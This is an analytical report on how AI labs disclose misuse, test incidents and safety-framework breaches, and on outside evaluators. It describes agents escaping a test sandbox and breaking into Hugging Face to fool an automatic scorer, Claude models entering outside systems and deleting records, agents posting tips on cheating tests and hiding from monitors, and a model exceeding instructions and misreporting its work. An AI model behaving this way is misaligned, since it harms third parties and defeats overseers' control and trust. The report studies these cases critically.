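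OpenAI changed its policy after the attack. In a letter to the Canadian government that February, it said a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before staff could refer the case. It also said that it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025 if the new criteria had been in place. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that the company never delivered the safety reforms it had promised. Outsiders can't settle that disagreement from individual stories. They would need to know how many threats OpenAI's staff reviewed, how many they wanted to refer and how many the company referred. OpenAI could publish those numbers without identifying anyone.

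Labs seem to find it easier to contact the authorities about foreign spies than about ordinary customers who might become violent. OpenAI said it had shared information on both of the influence operations in its October 2026 report. Such cases raise fewer privacy concerns and bring the lab goodwill from the government and good publicity. A lab gets much less credit for reporting a customer, and it could be sued if the report is mistaken.

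### What regular reporting could add

Online companies already publish some kinds of abuse figures under fixed rules. American law requires them to notify the CyberTipline, a national reporting service, when they find child sexual abuse material, though it doesn't require them to look for it. OpenAI sent 947 such reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. It attributed the increase partly to new ways of uploading images, more users and greater capacity to review material. The counts therefore can't show how much the underlying abuse increased, but readers can see that something changed and ask why.

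Comparing counts from different years can mislead when the counting rules change. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a new way of combining reports about the same viral incident. The organisation that runs the service published an adjusted figure of 29.2 million incidents for 2024 so that readers could allow for the change.

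The European Union's Digital Services Act requires more context. All but the smallest online services must publish a report at least once a year on the material they removed or restricted. They must sort these decisions by type of violation and detection method, and give the accuracy and error rates of their automated tools. Platforms must also report complaints and how often they reversed a decision. The Act mainly concerns material that users store or share, and it is less clear how far it applies to private conversations with a chatbot.

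Much of this would suit AI labs. A half-yearly table could list fraud, hacking, influence operations and threats of violence, with the number of accounts flagged, reviewed, banned and reinstated in each category. It could also show how many cases came from outside tips and how many the lab referred to the police. The lab could publish its most interesting cases alongside the table, so readers would know roughly how unusual those cases were.

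Other parts would be harder to adapt. Companies can often recognise a known abuse image by comparing it with a database, but a request for help with a computer script may come from a criminal or from someone trying to stop one. Labs would also have to agree on what to count. The Bangladeshi fake-news operation used 29 accounts, and the first group of accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba had nearly 5,000. Each is a single operation, but the second would add about 170 times as much to a total of banned accounts, so a useful table would need to give the number of operations as well as the number of accounts.

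Requiring labs to publish totals could also make the labs that search hardest look worse. If one lab finds 2,000 fraudsters and another finds 200 because it barely looks, a careless reader will think the second lab's product is safer. The second lab would then have a reason not to search harder, much as a duty to disclose can discourage testing. Publishing the results of the planted test cases would weaken that incentive, because a low count would not look good beside evidence that the lab misses nine operations out of ten.

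## What do labs do when their own tests bring bad news?

Misuse reports cover what customers do with a lab's models. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to report what their models had done during testing, with no customer involved. The models were working as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. A test can also bring less dramatic bad news, when the result suggests that a lab should hold back a product it is ready to sell.

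### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that models taking a hacking test had got out of their sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's security team had already detected and stopped the break-in, and the company had published a notice about it on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew at that point that an AI agent system was responsible, but not whose model was behind it.

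OpenAI took four more days to learn that the models were its own. In its August technical report, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's network, but at first nobody connected it to the break-in. The next day, staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere. When they warned Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those logins because of the break-in. OpenAI made its announcement a day later, eight days after the break-in ended.

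In that announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The sentence directly follows a description of the break-in, so many readers would have thought that OpenAI itself had caught the break-in. OpenAI later said that the alert concerned separate activity against its own systems, six days after the agents had finished with Hugging Face.

OpenAI was more candid in August about the warnings it had missed, none of which its July announcement had mentioned. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same hacking test that later produced the break-in, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI found that they had taken control of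 a piece of internal software, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The break-in began four days later.

Other details also came out in stages. Three days after the announcement, neither company had given the exact date of the attack (Fortune, 2026). On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. Around the same time Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI's update had seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's full report ran to 37 pages but left out the instructions the company had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

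OpenAI had good reason to withhold some of this. Describing an unpatched software flaw would have helped real attackers, and the company needed time to warn the other services. But it's hard to see how the date could have helped an attacker.

The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. In July, OpenAI said the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that OpenAI asked to review the incident, found that the agents could already produce answers. They had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest work. OpenAI may not have known this in July, but its first explanation was less disturbing.

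The July announcement also demonstrated what OpenAI's models could do. It described "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for special access to those models. That may be sound advice for the teams, but it also let OpenAI use its report of an accident to recruit users for the product that caused it, which few companies can do.

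OpenAI could have delayed announcing its July incident, but it could hardly have expected to keep it secret. Hugging Face had already found the break-in, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its investigation. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that about 100 people were involved in some way in OpenAI's own inquiry. Freedman and Hadfield's argument that no independent institution would have discovered the July incidents if the companies had stayed silent is therefore too strong in OpenAI's case.

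### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic's incidents are a better test of whether a lab will volunteer bad news, because the victims hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began searching its records on 23 July, in response to OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest dated from April.

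Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July, six days after it identified the incidents. The two organisations it reached hadn't detected anything, and it was still trying to contact the third. The cause was a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for Anthropic. The test environment had a live internet connection, although Claude was told in its instructions that there was none.

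Anthropic had the records all along, but nobody had searched them for this problem. OpenAI's announcement gave every other lab a reason to look, and made silence from a lab that ran similar tests more suspicious. It also made disclosure easier, since the second company to report such a failure looks less unusual than the first. Seetharaman and colleagues report that Google and Meta later found similar behaviour, after the Hugging Face incident prompted them to search. This is close to the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described.

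Publishing second also let Anthropic choose how to compare its incidents with OpenAI's. Its post listed several differences, including that Claude had used an open connection instead of breaking out. To protect the organisations, Anthropic withheld their names and promised to publish only one of the transcripts for now.

Several statements in the post turned out to be too favourable. Anthropic corrected them in a longer assessment after further tests.

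| What Anthropic said on 30 July | What it said later |
|---|---|
| Three incidents, the earliest in April | Four incidents, the earliest in January |
| The incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values or judgement | The models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly |
| The newest model stopped when it realised its target was real | The model may have stopped by luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode |
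| One model got into a database with several hundred rows of data | The same model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |

Anthropic attributed the errors partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. The AI agent it used to search the records missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic had also taken the models' written reasoning as evidence of what they believed. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

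A fast first report will contain mistakes, but a rough account in a week helps victims more than a perfect one in three months. Still, some honest mistakes should make a company look worse, and these four all made Anthropic look better. Further testing did support another reassuring claim from July, that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. A company with six days to explain an accident will probably examine the most damaging interpretation less thoroughly than the most comfortable one, even if everyone is sincere.

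The correction is still strong evidence of candour. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and reported finding no other case as serious. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had not shown that its models could misbehave this badly. However, Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while collecting records to share with METR, which was going to investigate the incidents, so it knew that outsiders would soon be reading the evidence.

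On 4 August, two independent testing organisations also reported more attempts by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to break into other people's systems, some of them successful. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says that one of them, the UK AI Security Institute, had documented 19 such actions. By then, a lab that kept quiet about its own tests risked someone else publishing first.

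### Incidents that other people announced

OpenAI was much slower to disclose some of its other incidents. For about two months in 2026, its agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki to share tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they made more than 15,000 edits, citing independent researchers called the Nightingale collective. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI looked at the site, so the researchers concluded that OpenAI's staff had discovered the activity and shut it down.

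OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and didn't say when it had learned of the incident. It argued that the incident resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such things.

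There was no agreed standard, but a company that says only that models sometimes cheat in tests hasn't told a website's owners that its software has taken over their site. The wiki's moderators had been deleting the agents' pages since June. OpenAI could also have mentioned the case after the Hugging Face break-in, when two members of Congress asked whether it knew of similar incidents. One of them says the company refused to answer.

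In a second example, Seetharaman and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health data portal in June. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI discovered this in August and told his government on 10 September, in an email to a general inbox. Albanese made the break-in public on 23 September.

| Incident | Who told the public first | How long the lab waited after learning of it |
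|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | One day |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic | Six days |
| German wiki | Reuters and independent researchers | Weeks, according to employees; OpenAI has not said |
| Australian health portal | Australia's prime minister | At least ten days before it told the government |

OpenAI acted fastest in the case where the victim had already gone public. The delays in the other two cases may also reflect their lower severity, since OpenAI has consistently called the Hugging Face break-in the worst incident it has found. OpenAI also had more to investigate by August. Neither the lower severity nor the heavier workload explains why it sent a notice about a break-in to a general inbox.

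On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The company said it would lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". Nine days later it disclosed that its agents had posted online 53 images from ChatGPT users, but declined to say when this had happened or whether the images showed real people. With the date, users could have worked out how long their pictures had been exposed.

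Company lawyers tightly controlled and shaped the investigation, according to two people familiar with it. Reuters had earlier reported that lawyers discouraged investigators from looking beyond the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI denies. Lawyers have legitimate work in an investigation like this, such as protecting other companies' data and advising on duties to notify victims. But a written record creates legal risk, which also gives them a reason to keep an inquiry narrow.

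### Two dozen incidents or tens of thousands?

In late September, two news reports gave very different impressions of the scale of the problem. Seetharaman and colleagues quoted one person's estimate that OpenAI had found about two dozen incidents by the middle of the month, and said the number was still rising. A day later, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands.

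Both figures could be right, because the sources counted different things. Mills' total includes failed attempts and some tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the labs. Labs also run enormous numbers of tests. If a model tried something forbidden in 1% of a million runs, the lab would have 10,000 incidents to examine, even if every attempt had failed.

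Readers can learn little about how badly a model behaves from a count of incidents without the number of runs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic had designed those tasks so that escaping was the only way to solve them, so the rate is a reasonable way to compare models on the same tasks but a poor guide to ordinary use. Anthropic also published how many transcripts it had examined in its search for real break-ins.

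OpenAI has described its own review mostly by size. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* reported on 2 October that the company was analysing about 50 petabytes of data and had notified more than 100 organisations. The number of organisations is useful, although it doesn't separate break-ins from spam. The amount of data shows that the review is large, but not how many runs OpenAI has checked or what share of them went wrong.

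Some employees had apparently already known that the problem was not new. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) quoted an OpenAI staff member who had told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. OpenAI had said on 28 July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. That statement has held up, but it covered only incidents of that severity, and most people were asking a broader question.

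Both labs accepted delays to their model development once the incidents were public. Anthropic temporarily paused some training at the end of August (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*). In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

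### xAI's limit on lying

A bad result before a launch puts more direct strain on a lab's promises. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checks whether labs keep the promises in their safety frameworks. Gallagher presents the group's findings on four companies in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

The simplest case is xAI, which makes the Grok models. In August 2025 it published a Risk Management Framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. This test measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when the conversation gives it a reason to lie. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

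xAI's answer was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act as agents, as coding models often do. The reply is persuasive. A programmer relies on a coding agent to report truthfully whether its program passed the tests and which files it changed, so lying matters a good deal in that job. MASK may be a poor measure of that kind of honesty, but then xAI should have chosen another test for coding models when it wrote the rule, and not after a model had failed.

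xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it must be the rate of lying, because she also says that it falls just below the limit. Such a narrow pass is weak evidence that the model meets the standard. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that really lied 51% of the time would still score 49% or lower about once in ten attempts. A lab that tested several versions could find one that passed by luck. Nothing shows that xAI did this, but a single published score can't rule it out.

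### Disputes at OpenAI and Google

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for hacking ability. Whether the release complied with the company's safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework, depends on how one sentence is interpreted. The Midas Project says that the framework required safeguards against misalignment, or behaviour the developers didn't intend, for a model with this rating. In the introduction to its safety report for the model, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards that went with the rating, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

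OpenAI defended itself by saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the rule has a serious weakness. If a safeguard depends on an ability that the lab can't measure reliably, no test result will ever clearly require it. The lab can then keep releasing models without the safeguard until the ability can be measured reliably. Under a more cautious rule, the lab would assume that the model has the ability until a test shows otherwise. OpenAI did at least disclose the discrepancy, and without page 29 its critics would have had much less evidence.

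Google's dispute is about which model it had tested. On 12 February 2026 it released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

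The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

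That inference is plausible but unconfirmed. It also matters less than it seems to, because Google's promise depends on performance, not the name of the underlying model. A 53-point increase looks material either way, although a puzzle score doesn't show whether a model has become more dangerous. If Google ran further tests before the launch, as it says, it may have kept its promise to evaluate. Its failure would then be publishing nothing from those tests, which left outsiders with only a spokesperson's assurance.

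### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic used to make the strictest promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it would pause development if a model reached a specified level of dangerous ability and the company couldn't provide the matching safeguards. Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0, published in February 2026.

One reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, was that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher). Finding that a model had those capabilities could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept going. Karnofsky doesn't believe that the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

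The pressure could be enormous and every judgement still reasonable, because tests for dangerous abilities often give unclear results that sensible people can interpret either way. Suppose a lab faces ten borderline decisions. Without pressure, its staff might decide five times that the model had crossed the line. Under pressure, they might decide so only once or never. Each decision would look defensible by itself. The bias would appear only in the pattern, and outsiders rarely see enough cases to notice it.

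Anthropic's other reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted this in July 2024, arguing that labs would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that the investors and suppliers who pay for training new models won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns.

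One argument for the change doesn't depend on Anthropic's profits. If a bad result no longer triggers a pause, staff have less reason to explain it away, so the lab's reports may become more accurate. The drawback is that an accurate report of danger no longer obliges the company to do anything. Anthropic's behaviour since then gives some reason for optimism, because it published the damaging corrections to its July account and paused some training without a rule that forced it to. But it did both under heavy public attention, so they are weak evidence of how it would handle a bad result that nobody else knew about.

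Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes a Future of Life Institute review that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI and chose several reviewers who share its concerns, so its grades for the companies deserve some caution, though the removal of a written promise is easier to verify than a grade.

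### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI went against this trend in September 2026, when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. Free Press Journal says the model went beyond a user's instructions and failed to report accurately what it had done.

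This is the clearest example among these cases of a lab's own tests stopping a product. But the reports omit what score the model needed, how far it fell short and whether earlier models had passed the same tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the standard was strict or the model was unusually bad. A lab that announces a cancellation gets credit for its caution either way.

Three things could explain why OpenAI stopped this model when other labs, and OpenAI itself, had pressed on with theirs.

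| Case | Was the rule clear? | How could outsiders learn of the problem? | What would caution probably have cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Yes, it was a number | The score was public | A delay to a new product |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI says no, its critics say yes | OpenAI mentioned it on page 29 | New safeguards, or a delay to its best coding model |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Fairly clear | The next model's launch gave a clue | Perhaps a week |
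| Anthropic's promise to pause | Yes, but the test results needed judgement | Anthropic published the new policy | Possibly months of lost ground |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public limit was reported | Customers would have met the faults in use | A modest delay, with an earlier Astra already on sale |

How clear a lab's rule is explains little of the pattern. xAI had the clearest rule and released a model that broke it within a week, while OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though no published threshold required it to. A clear rule does make a breach much easier to prove. Proving xAI's breach only requires comparing 71.9 with the limit of 50, whereas the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex requires a close reading of a policy document.

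The chance of discovery affects how labs handle incidents more than it affects their releases. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in a day after it found the link, when the victim was already investigating, but took much longer to disclose cases that few outsiders knew about. Anthropic is the main exception, although it disclosed its incidents when every lab was under suspicion. Discovery did little to stop the releases. xAI's failing score was public and OpenAI described its own problem in print, which suggests that neither company expected to suffer much for it.

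Most of the cases fit the idea that labs act on bad results when they have less to lose by delaying than by going ahead. Anthropic risked the largest loss by promising to pause, and it removed the promise. OpenAI lost comparatively little by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, launched the mid-range GPT-6.1 Sol soon afterwards, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Releasing the shelved model would also have been unusually risky, because it overstepped its instructions and misreported its work at a time when newspapers were describing OpenAI's agents doing similar things to other people's websites. Google's case fits less well, because new tests for Deep Think would apparently have taken very little time.

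OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, differently. Nolan reports that OpenAI's own evaluations had found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning revealed about possible misbehaviour, which makes the model harder to monitor. OpenAI published that result and released the model anyway. The two faults are different, since a model that is hard to monitor may still behave well, and OpenAI may have judged only this one acceptable. But GPT-6 Astra was also the new flagship, with no newer model ready to replace it.

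## Do outside evaluators remove the conflict?

An outside evaluator doesn't lose customers when a lab's model fails a test, so it should report the results more honestly than the lab would. But the lab usually chooses the evaluator, decides what it may see and can decline to invite it back, which gives the evaluator its own reasons to be lenient. The best evidence of how much this dependence matters comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India.

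### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that submitted inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Yet auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the readings properly. The regulator trusted the audits so little that it barely reviewed them.

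Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. Half of the factories, chosen at random, entered a new system with four changes:

1. Each factory had to use an auditor that the trial had assigned to it at random.
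2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated some of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat visit was 20%.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the agency's.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very low reading. Under the new system, the rate of false passes was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%.

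Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at factories under the new system. The improvement therefore came mainly from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

The factories' average pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts. They presumably expected the regulator to receive reliable reports and act on them.

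Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself in the second year, but that evidence didn't come from the randomized comparison. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

### What carries over to AI

Assigning AI evaluators at random would help even if they were all honest. Suppose five evaluators use different but defensible methods, and would report that the same model deceives users in 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6% of tests. A lab that knows their past work can hire the one likely to report 2%. Random assignment would give 4% on average.

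Paying evaluators from a central fund would change less, because some AI evaluators already refuse the labs' money. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It accepts free use of the labs' models. It needs access from a lab above all, and a central fund can't buy that unless the lab agrees or the law requires it.

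Repeat checks are the hardest part of the Gujarat audits to copy. An agency there could return to the same place, measure the same pollutant and compare it with a legal limit, but AI evaluators have no standard way to measure deception. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says that inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Results also depend on the software around a model, since better tools can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

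AI evaluators also write too few reports for occasional checks to catch much. A Gujarat audit team could cover up to 15 factories a year. If it cheated at all 15, and each had an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, the agency would have about a 96% chance of revisiting at least one. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that wrote two misleading reports a year would have only a 36% chance of facing a check on at least one. A similar scheme for AI would have to check most reports.

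The consequences of a bad result also differ. Gujarat's regulator could fine or close a factory, while a critical evaluation usually brings an AI lab only some bad publicity. Proposals to license outside verifiers would change that, but they need new laws.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for hidden misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing this late could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on a lab's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Someone who tests only the finished model can't examine those procedures.

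In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like employees have. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team on 15 October. Six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace, and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic compared them with the examiners who work inside banks.

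A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire specialises in analysing what happens inside a model. Three of the arrangements have published enough terms to compare:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
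| Team and time | Six staff, ongoing | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What evaluators can see | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved employees | A handful of models, with selected tests and records |
| What they publish | Their findings, with no veto for Anthropic | Two reports on their methods, conclusions and limits | One report, covering released models only |
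| What the lab may remove | Material in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

The lab chose the evaluator in every case, but that doesn't by itself mean it chose a lenient one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four of OpenAI's picks credible and notes that nobody forced the company to invite them. A lab that wants trust has a reason to avoid evaluators known to be lenient. But that reason applies only when the lab's audience can tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one, and few members of the public can.

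OpenAI's arrangements give evaluators much less access than Altman promised. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the Nightingale group, whose researchers uncovered the agents' use of the German wiki. Von Arx said only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time.

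The rules on conversations with staff may matter most. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in the company before any substantive discussion, so an employee with a complaint about management would have to let management know. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, in a dispute that involved contact with METR, gives staff another reason to be cautious.

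Apollo also can't publish what it learns in an approved conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. A fair argument for this rule is that an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the deal.

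Transluce has a similar right. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too much, because readers can see where to be suspicious.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more restrictive. Evaluators wanted to work inside labs largely because models can cause harm before release, and at that stage Transluce can report what it finds only to OpenAI. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. The committee may act on them, but it is part of the organisation that controls OpenAI. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep unreleased products secret, but it could still allow a short statement on whether Transluce had found a serious problem in one.

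Goodfire works more like a contractor. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that a lab might buy has an unusually large financial reason to stay on good terms with that lab. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators rule out holding equity in the lab or depending on it financially.

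Labs can also influence when a report comes out. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes seven principles that OpenAI published in September. One gives a lab time to fix a problem before an evaluator makes it public. This delay is reasonable for a working attack, but not for a finding that the lab tested too little or ignored a warning.

### What METR could say about Anthropic

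METR's first large assessment after Anthropic's announcement shows what an evaluator with deep access can add. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This question is sensitive because a lab whose models help build their successors may develop new models faster than anyone can check them.

In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. There, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less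 than two".

The public wording was accurate, but it left out the uncertainty and put the company on the reassuring side of a round number, and readers could not tell how close the estimate was to that number. An outside tester with access only to the finished model could not have found this kind of understatement.

METR then made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its main statistical analysis gave 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about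 equally well.

Press coverage left out some of these qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's conclusion was narrower, since progress on tasks that a computer can grade may not carry over to research that requires judgement.

METR also declined to use a more dramatic number from informal polls, in which Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and pointed out that it doesn't measure how much faster the research as a whole gets done. Someone may set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day and still wait a week for the computers to run it.

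Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

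The reason for withholding details is more convincing here than for most topics. A detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research might well help competitors do the same, which would worsen the problem METR was studying. But withholding those details also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and Anthropic decides which facts to withhold for this reason.

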